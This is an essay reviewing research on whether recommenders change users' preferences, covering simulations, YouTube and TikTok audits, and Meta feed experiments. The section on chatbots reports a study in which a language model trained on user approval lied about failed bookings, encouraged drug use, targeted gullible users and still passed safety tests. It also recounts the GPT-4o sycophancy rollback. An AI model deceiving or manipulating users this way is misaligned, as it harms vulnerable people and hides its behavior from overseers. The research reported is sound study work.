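A recommender can raise engagement by finding what people already like, but it might also do so by changing what they like. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that algorithms built to maximize clicks change people's preferences. He says the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", not simply to show people items they like to click. In his account, people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making users' views more extreme. Russell names the resurgence of fascism as one consequence and the end of NATO as a possible one.

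The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes this passage and asks for evidence. Its author accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people's preferences but doubts that current ones do, because making people more predictable is probably hard. The gains would therefore be small compared with random noise and with what a system can gain by matching people's existing tastes.

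Russell's argument has four premises:

1. People with more predictable tastes engage more.
2. What a recommender shows can change people's tastes.
3. The recommender's objective covers enough time for the change to pay off.
4. Training finds this strategy even though there are easier ways to raise engagement.

Predictability does help a recommender get engagement, provided that the user predictably likes something. Suppose one person likes a random half of all videos, and another likes only the half that are about football. The recommender gets 50% engagement from the first and nearly 100% from the football fan. A person who ignores every video is just as predictable as the fan but produces no engagement. So predictability gives a platform no particular reason to prefer extremists to football fans, unless people with extreme views really are easier to serve.

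### How long a change in taste takes to pay off

Suppose a user engages with 50% of the items a recommender currently shows. For ten steps, the recommender could instead show content that shifts the user's tastes. The user would engage with only 30% of that content, but with 80% of what the recommender shows afterwards.

| Steps counted | Engagements if the system serves current tastes | Engagements if it shifts tastes first |
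|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |

Shifting the user's tastes lowers total engagement over ten steps but raises it a lot over a hundred. If the system discounts future engagement instead of using a fixed horizon, shifting tastes raises the discounted total once the discount factor exceeds about 0.91. The VK music recommender used a factor of 0.9 per track and Kuaishou's retention policy used 0.95 per session, so realistic systems could fall on either side of that threshold.

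The result also depends on how much tastes can change. Over 100 steps, the ten poor steps lose two engagements and a successful shift then gains 27, so the gains offset the losses if the attempt works on about 7% of users and leaves the others' tastes unchanged. But a jump from 50% to 80% is far larger than any that platforms report. If the shift raised engagement only to 51%, it would take 210 steps to make up the loss. A real system would have to detect a small, delayed gain in noisy data, which supports the forum post's doubts.

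Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, proved a general version of the result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a believer, and it gains 100 points each time after that, so it comes out ahead from the third step. The theorem covers permanent changes that the system can reliably cause. If the average reward after such a change is higher than the system could ever get without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon makes the change.

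The theorem identifies the policy with the highest reward but does not show whether training would find it. Shortening the horizon would not fully solve the problem, because some influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

### Hidden incentives in myopic systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how Russell's scenario could arise even in myopic recommenders, although myopia seems to rule it out. Most production recommenders are myopic. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. The training method may hide an incentive to cause this shift, so that the system doesn't learn to act on it, but a seemingly harmless change to the training can reveal the incentive.

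The researchers tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners behaved that way. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation raised their later rewards, so their copies spread. In large populations, learners often ended up cooperating, although each one still trained only on its immediate reward.

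Instagram's automated search for value-model weights resembles this outer process because it keeps whichever weights raise sessions. If a setting makes the users in its test group easier to please, the extra sessions count in that setting's favor. But the change in taste would have to be fast enough to appear during the test and large enough to distinguish from everything else that affects sessions.

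The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that more accurate models might be more prone to the problem.

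As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple games but failed in the news recommender. A platform could similarly move users between versions during a test, but it could then no longer measure how one version affects return visits.

### Experiments on simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) rewarded a simulated recommender only for clicks, and it learned to polarize users because that brought more clicks later. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend had recommendations been unable to affect preferences. This test is useful because nobody has to look for a plan inside the system.

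Each of their five simulated users receives 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, the chance that they click on their own side's posts rises, to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarize people.

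The system learned a three-stage strategy by trial and error. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, showed mostly opposing content in the next quarter, and then showed content from the user's own side for the rest. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, because nothing it showed could change that user's preferences.

However, tampering added little reward. A simple rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks with the best-performing source got similar rewards, though its random posts would have polarized some users by accident. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could forbid tampering without losing much reward, at least in a setting this simple.

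The loss was much larger in Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell also co-wrote. The researchers simulated users who choose more consistently when they have certain tastes, so the recommender gains more from those tastes. They then scored the items users picked separately by the users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

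| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, with items that users would have found worthless before their tastes shifted. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. Penalizing these shifts fixed most of the problem but cut the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, to below the myopic one's. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that considers a 0.15% rise in sessions a success would probably disagree.

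The more practical contribution is a way to predict how a recommender would change users' tastes before it is launched. The team trained a model on simulated histories of what users saw and chose. The model inferred the users' changing tastes almost as well as a method given the simulation's true rules. A platform could try this with its own logs, but it would have to assume how tastes lead to choices, and it could never check the inferred tastes against the real ones.

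All three simulations assume that content changes tastes, so they cannot be evidence that it does, as the researchers acknowledge. Carroll and colleagues even chose their setup so that a system optimizing for the long term would act on its incentive to change tastes.

Real users may also resist. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, modeled people who click less when their opinions drift too far from where they began. If the recommendations and friends' opinions stay far enough from a person's starting point, the chance of clicking falls toward zero and the platform loses engagement. But this defense requires people to notice the drift and mind it. The model also assumes a constant pull back toward the original opinion. If a user with no social network starts at 0, keeps clicking on content at 1, and gives weights of 0.5 to the original opinion,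 0.2 to the current one and 0.3 to the content, their opinion settles at 0.375. It returns to 0 once they stop clicking, so that user cannot undergo a lasting preference shift in the model.

### Learning, persuasion and manipulation

Preference shift is only one of several reasons people's clicks change. Suppose a woman who never watched cycling videos now watches them every day. She may have learned from a video that a bike path runs past her office, while still wanting the same pleasant commute as before. A video may have openly argued that cycling would improve her health and persuaded her. She may have come to love the sport after weeks of race highlights, which would be a preference shift. Or she may not have changed at all, and the recommender finally found an interest it had missed.

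Manipulation is harder to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe it using incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each. A system has an incentive if influencing people would increase its reward in training, but it may never learn to influence them. It has intent, in their sense, only if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects an objective. That is hard to establish for a recommender that just computes a learned score. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests basing intent on the designers' aims or on the effects they could have foreseen, as the law does with negligence. A company that knew its feed was changing people could then be responsible even if the algorithm did no planning.

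Covertness distinguishes many cases of manipulation from persuasion, since people usually know when someone is trying to persuade them. But guilt trips can be manipulative even when the target sees what is happening, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out. A covertness test would also count feeds that serve people well as manipulative, because few people understand how any feed works. Harm is an imperfect test too, since a default that gets more people to register as organ donors may bypass their judgment and still do good.

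### Why "natural" preferences are hard to define

Showing that a recommender shifted someone's preferences, or harmed them by doing so, requires knowing what the person would have wanted otherwise. The earlier calculation of optimization power had the same problem with behavior, but behavior is at least observable.

One option is to compare people with their past selves. This treats all change as suspect, including a teenager's growing interest in politics or a reader's change of mind after a good article. The 2022 simulation used a random recommender as its main baseline, on the grounds that it does not steer anyone. The study's ideal baseline was how tastes would develop in a person who could see and absorb everything available, but no such person exists. A random feed is a poor substitute because it would consist mostly of videos that bore the user, and a bored user might lose interest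 in video altogether. Removing the recommender doesn't produce natural preferences either, since friends, advertising and search engines would still influence the person.

Even with a perfect baseline, it would be unclear which version of a person's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. A system that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at the end does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because he will then approve of the change. A system that maximizes his original preferences keeps him as he was, which is good if he began as a skeptic and bad if he began as a believer. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of Bob would prefer it to doing nothing, and in his case no active policy meets that test.

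They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people who have not solved it still manage to help friends whose wishes change. But an engineer cannot simply add a penalty for unnatural changes in taste to the value model.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

The best real-world evidence on this feedback between a recommender and its users comes from a campaign meant to reduce engagement. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For about a week, the platform slightly raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyzed a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the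 treatment group.

The treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night during the campaign and 2.18% more time overall. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the boost ended and then became indistinguishable from the control group's. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers think this happened because the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign forced it to show them more, they watched, and the system updated its recommendations. As evidence, the researchers found that categories popular with celebrity fans gained a larger share of the feed, while live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

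If that interpretation is right, the recommender discovered existing tastes rather than creating new ones. The study would then be evidence of a feedback loop, in which a brief change in content alters behavior and then future recommendations, but not evidence that preferences changed. Nobody asked the users what they wanted before or after the change in content. The fading effects would fit a temporary habit at least as well as a lasting change in taste.

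The explanation has some gaps. After the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only about 0.6% in relative terms, from 2.03% to 2.04% of the feed, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. People may watch more games late at night, so the extra night use could have caused some of the change in the feed rather than resulted from it. Users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content seemed to respond most, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so to account for the average effect, late-night use among the people reached by the campaign must have risen by about 93%, a surprisingly large response to one short video.

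Ordinary retraining on new clicks would have been enough to produce this result. The platform did not plan it, and the recommender did not need to optimize over a long horizon. A change in people's tastes could spread through a feed in the same way, even if no system had an incentive to cause it. Testing for such a change requires both surveys and logs, which field experiments on political feeds have provided for opinions.

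### Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers can also train chatbots on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which creates a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small safety-trained language model and trained it further on approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behavior. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to take drugs when they wanted that encouragement.

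The most worrying result is that when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers made this fairly easy by including hints in the background information that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Still, a platform that looked only at average effects could miss this kind of targeting, whether in a chatbot or in a feed.

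Most of this behavior exploits what users already want, and it didn't require a long horizon, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. One setting is closer to Russell's scenario. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later in the conversation if they tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. It was increasing its later reward by changing the user's decision, although the researchers call the simulated feedback in this setting unrealistic.

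Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the manipulative behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

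A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, but some expert testers had felt that its behavior was off. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the flattery was obvious to so many people. It would have been much harder to detect if the model had flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users.

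## YouTube audits with bots and the rabbit-hole hypothesis

The rabbit-hole hypothesis is that following recommendations leads users step by step to more extreme content. It is a narrower version of Russell's claim that algorithms make people's political views more extreme, and researchers can test it on a real platform. Most tests concern YouTube, where recommendations produce 70% of watch time, according to the company.

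### What would confirm the hypothesis

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles from rabbit holes. In a filter bubble, a feed keeps offering people videos from their own side, so someone who watches videos about gun rights gets more of them. In a rabbit hole, the videos also become more extreme as the person follows them, leading for example from gun rights to armed militias.

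Blaming the recommender for radicalizing people requires two more findings. The recommended videos have to be more extreme than what the same person would have watched without the recommendations, since some people would have searched for the militias anyway. Watching the videos also has to change what the person believes, and bot audits can't test that.

### From newspaper articles to audits

The rabbit-hole hypothesis reached the public through the press. In February 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that when viewers showed a political bias, YouTube often recommended more extreme videos with the same bias. A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging. Tufekci thought YouTube might be "one of the most powerful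 radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels and compared three political communities. The mildest was the "Intellectual Dark Web" of contrarian academics and podcasters. Next came the "Alt-lite", whose members flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them, and then the openly white supremacist "Alt-right". Many people who had commented only on the milder channels later commented on Alt-right ones.

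The study had weaker evidence about the algorithm. In more than two million recommendations, Alt-lite channels were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but Alt-right channels were reachable only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much the algorithm had contributed in earlier years.

Later in 2019, Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev argued the opposite in *Algorithmic Extremism*, reporting that recommendations favored mainstream channels over radical ones. Both teams collected recommendations without a viewing history, so neither could show what YouTube recommends to a regular viewer of radical channels. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded that the recommender can lead viewers to problematic content, but noted that restricted access limited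 researchers' methods.

YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content. It claimed that watch time from recommendations of such content fell by 50%, and later claimed a 70% drop for recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, pointed out that nobody outside the company had checked these figures against data on what people watched.

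### Separating the algorithm from the user

Viewing logs cannot settle the question because they don't show what people would have watched without recommendations. Most don't show which videos the recommender offered, either. Researchers can still look for indirect signs in the logs. The University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* summarizes a study that compared people's political viewing on YouTube with their browsing elsewhere. If the algorithm were radicalizing people, they should consume more radical content on YouTube than off it. Their consumption on YouTube was closely related to their consumption elsewhere, which suggests people bring their tastes with them. The recommender could still have offered more extreme videos than people chose to watch.

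In a simple audit, a bot watches a few starting videos and then clicks on recommendations. This shows what YouTube offers a viewer who makes no choices, but not whether the recommendations make real people's viewing more partisan. Even if the bot ends up watching partisan videos, a real person with the same history might have picked more partisan ones.

### The counterfactual bot experiment

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. Its viewing histories came from a representative panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. The team drew sequences of 120 videos from the records of 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and grouped the sequences by the news they contained. Far-right news dominated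 only about 1% of the sequences that included any news, so the team oversampled far-right sequences. The main experiment used 32 centrist sequences and 93 far-right ones, including 17 with the heaviest far-right viewing.

Each run had four steps:

1. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of the same person's sequence, so YouTube had the same information about each of them.
2. The control bot watched the person's next 60 videos.
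3. Three counterfactual bots followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always took the top video in the sidebar next to the current video ("up next"), one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers subtracted the partisanship of each counterfactual bot's videos from that of the control bot's.

The researchers repeated most runs two or three times because YouTube does not give identical accounts identical recommendations. They gave each video its channel's partisan score, negative for the left and positive for the right. The average score was 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Videos within one standard deviation of zero counted as centrist, and those more than two away counted as far left or far right.

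The real users watched more partisan videos than the bots that relied on recommendations. The table shows the baseline gap from a regression that also accounts for what each person had watched before.

| How the bot chose | Control bot's score minus counterfactual bot's | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

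The gap was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. With the up-next rule, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, and each centrist video narrowed it by about 0.001. For someone who had watched 30 of each, the estimated gap was 0.029 + 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.089, or slightly more than one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports only small differences for centrist users, with effect sizes below 0.2.

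The gap also stayed about the same throughout the 60 videos. If recommendations had gradually led the bots toward the far right while the real users' viewing held steady, the gap would have shrunk. The team found similar results for people who watched mostly far-left content and for bots that subscribed to the person's three most visited channels.

Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that such a burst mostly signals a change in the person's own interests. Bots with the same bursts in their histories watched less partisan content afterwards than the real users did, which suggests that the recommender was not overreacting to the bursts.

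A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's, whether the bot had started with 30 videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Someone who loses interest in extreme content may therefore keep seeing some of it on the homepage, but their recommendations mostly adjust to what they now watch.

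These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers toward the extremes. They are weaker evidence about how much extreme content people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. Suppose the homepage offers 15 videos, three of them far-right, and a user always clicks on one of the three. A bot choosing at random would pick a far-right video only a fifth of the time, so the user would look much more partisan than the recommendations, even though the recommender supplied every video the user watched. The experiment compares users' own choices with passively following recommendations, and the recommender is present in both cases.

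### Audits and panels with other results

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) found more cause for concern. Its 100,000 bots were each trained on 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right, and then followed up-next recommendations for 20 steps. The homepage mostly matched the bots' training. The first recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for the very-right bots and very left 58% of the time for the very-left bots.

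The audit is good evidence of a filter bubble, though an incomplete one, because even the most partisan bots saw some videos from the other side. The videos' political slant showed little sign of a rabbit hole. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left bots and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right ones.

However, the share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the bots encountered at least one such recommendation. The list is broad, covering Intellectual Dark Web and socialist channels as well as white supremacist ones, but none of the training videos came from channels on it.

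The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Haroon and colleagues compared later recommendations with earlier ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what a real person went on to watch. A feed can become slightly more extreme over time and still be milder than the user's own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also object that some bot audits assume far more extreme viewing than any real person's. Haroon and colleagues, however, scored individual videos by their audience on Twitter, which could capture differences that a single score for a whole channel misses.

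Audits also disagree about which political side YouTube favors. Haroon and colleagues found a bias to the right, and even bots trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, another team says its 2023 audit of YouTube found a skew to the left. Differences in training, scoring and timing could all contribute to this disagreement, so neither result is a good basis for a general claim about YouTube's political bias.

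Chen and colleagues studied real people. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that logged their viewing and the recommendations they saw. The researchers looked for visits to "extremist" channels, such as that of the white supremacist David Duke, and to "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 21.8% of the time spent on alternative channels. The researchers then counted rabbit-hole events, adding four conditions one at a time.

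| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Most viewing of these channels came from a small, committed audience. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and subscribers to at least one such channel accounted for 84.7% of the views. About half of the visits to alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube. Viewers also tended to have high hostile sexism scores in a 2018 survey. Predicted viewing of alternative channels was 0.4 minutes a week for people with the lowest score and 383 minutes for those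 with the highest.

The survey came before the viewing data, so what people watched in 2020 can't have caused their answers, though what they watched before 2018 might have. A subscription is also an imperfect sign of independent interest, because people may subscribe to a channel that YouTube recommended. Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound and suggest that susceptible people may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its system. Even 3% of YouTube's 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, if the rate held for all of them, though for many that might mean a single video.

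### Changing the recommendations for real viewers

Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. The first dealt with gun control and the others with the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while the other group's were evenly split between the two sides.

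The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose conservative ones 12 points more often. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered was enough to explain the effect. When the recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in one study, and those who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner in another.

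Slanted recommendations hardly changed people's opinions. In the third study, they made policy views more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives, and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The other comparisons of slanted and balanced recommendations found no significant effect on policy views, although the experiments could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The method could also detect persuasion, since moderates given slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative if they had started with a conservative video than if they had started with a liberal one.

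The fourth experiment simulated a rabbit hole. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The sequence that became more extreme had no detectable additional effect on their opinions.

One objection is that radicalization takes longer than one sitting. Liu and colleagues reply that their participants watched for 23 minutes on average, whereas the median exposure in comparable experiments published in the same journal over a decade was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found strong effects. This is good evidence that one session can be long enough to influence people, but it does not show whether effects would accumulate over hundreds of sessions. For ethical reasons, the team also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism, which were central to the original fears.

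### Shorts and TikTok

Short-video feeds give users less choice because the app plays one recommended video after another. If recommenders generally tended to radicalize people, the effect should be easier to see in these feeds. So far, audits have mostly found a kind of drift other than radicalization.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) followed chains of recommendations from videos about subjects such as Taiwan's presidential election and found that the feed moved quickly toward entertainment and other nonpolitical topics. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) analyzed images from the videos and also found that topics shifted along the chains, in different ways for political and general content.

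On TikTok the result depends on the topic. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, with a language model deciding which videos each account would watch and like. One set of accounts first watched videos on a single divisive topic. For the next 15 days, they responded to videos that matched their topic and viewpoint, and also to any cooking videos that appeared. Each topic had eight accounts, which together got this many videos about it:

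| Topic | Videos recommended |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually took over the feeds of the accounts interested in climate change, vaccines and the flat earth. The political accounts still saw more politics than cooking, but the feeds of those that liked only one side did not become increasingly one-sided. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. This is hard to establish because the accounts also liked cooking videos, although TikTok treated vaccines and US politics very differently even though their hashtags were similarly popular.

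TikTok's feed favored Republicans during the 2024 US election campaign. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 week-long runs with bots that first watched up to 400 videos from supporters of one party. Republican bots got about 11.5% more content favorable to their own party than Democratic bots did. Democratic bots got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican bots did, most of it attacking Democrats. Likes, comments and other public engagement figures could not explain the difference.

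Even so, the cause may not be a rule that favors Republicans. Most of the Democratic training videos came from officeholders' accounts, while the Republican ones came more from independent creators, and TikTok may treat the two audiences differently. A year later, accounts that Pecher and colleagues trained on both sides of US politics got mostly left-leaning videos, perhaps because of events at the time. In the 2024 audit, the amount of political content jumped after training and stayed above the level for untrained accounts, but it declined during the week instead of growing as the rabbit-hole hypothesis would predict.

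### What bots cannot detect

Bots have no preferences that recommendations could change. Suppose a woman clicks on a recommended conspiracy video out of boredom, becomes curious and spends the next month searching for more. A bot that copies her history would watch all of those videos, and researchers would attribute the difference between her viewing and the recommendations to her own preferences, even though the first recommendation might have changed them. The study of bursts has the same limitation, since it can show that a person's interests changed but not why.

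The copied histories also include videos that people found through earlier recommendations. Starting all four bots from the same history makes the comparison fair from that point on, but the comparison then can't measure any influence the recommender had before it. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and copied only desktop use. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that the speed mattered but cannot rule it out.

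Averages can also hide effects on small groups. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly addressed this by oversampling heavy far-right viewers, but the people most at risk may be moderates who have not yet changed. If one moderate in 1,000 were susceptible, a random sample of 32 would have about a 3% chance of including at least one. Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects in subgroups defined by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and found none, but they acknowledge that their samples could miss a small vulnerable group.

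Tufekci may also have been right about YouTube in 2018. Nobody outside the company can recreate the old recommender, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period after 2019. But Liu and colleagues made recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own and still found little effect on opinions. Their result makes it less likely that the old system radicalized large numbers of viewers, at least on ordinary policy questions and through short sessions.

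Partisanship is also only one possible harm. A left-right score would miss a feed that steers a teenager toward extreme dieting or an anxious parent toward false medical advice. The choice of measure mattered a great deal in Haroon and colleagues' study, where the share of problematic channels doubled while the average slant hardly changed. Every audit also takes the available videos as given. If a recommender rewards creators for angrier videos, the whole catalogue can become angrier over the years, and comparing bots' paths through it would not detect the change.

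## Field experiments on feed algorithms and political views

Since 2020, researchers have altered the feeds of many thousands of real people for one week to six months and then asked them about politics, to measure effects that studies using bots cannot. Turning off algorithmic ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no measurable effect on people's views, but turning it on at X made some views more conservative. Ranking hostile posts lower made people feel slightly warmer toward the other party.

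Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and a wider gap between the two ratings means more polarization.

### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics run experiments on its live feeds. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known one. A random group of consenting users got a chronological feed, which shows posts in order of time, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic ranking. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, with surveys before and after the change.

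The chronological group spent substantially less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of Facebook posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and those from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout.

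Other experiments in the project also found no effect on political attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which reduced time on Facebook by about 5%. Another cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third for three months, and none of eight preregistered attitudes changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) studied 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks.

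The most recent experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin, removed posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Half of the nearly 16,000 participants got the filtered feeds for three months. Their exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, changed on either platform. However, the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, as misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

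The volunteers were also unusual. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation on Facebook agreed to take part, and the control group in the reshares experiment spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Most had presumably used the ranked feed for years, so removing it for three months may have come too late to undo its effects.

### Emergency changes during the Meta experiment

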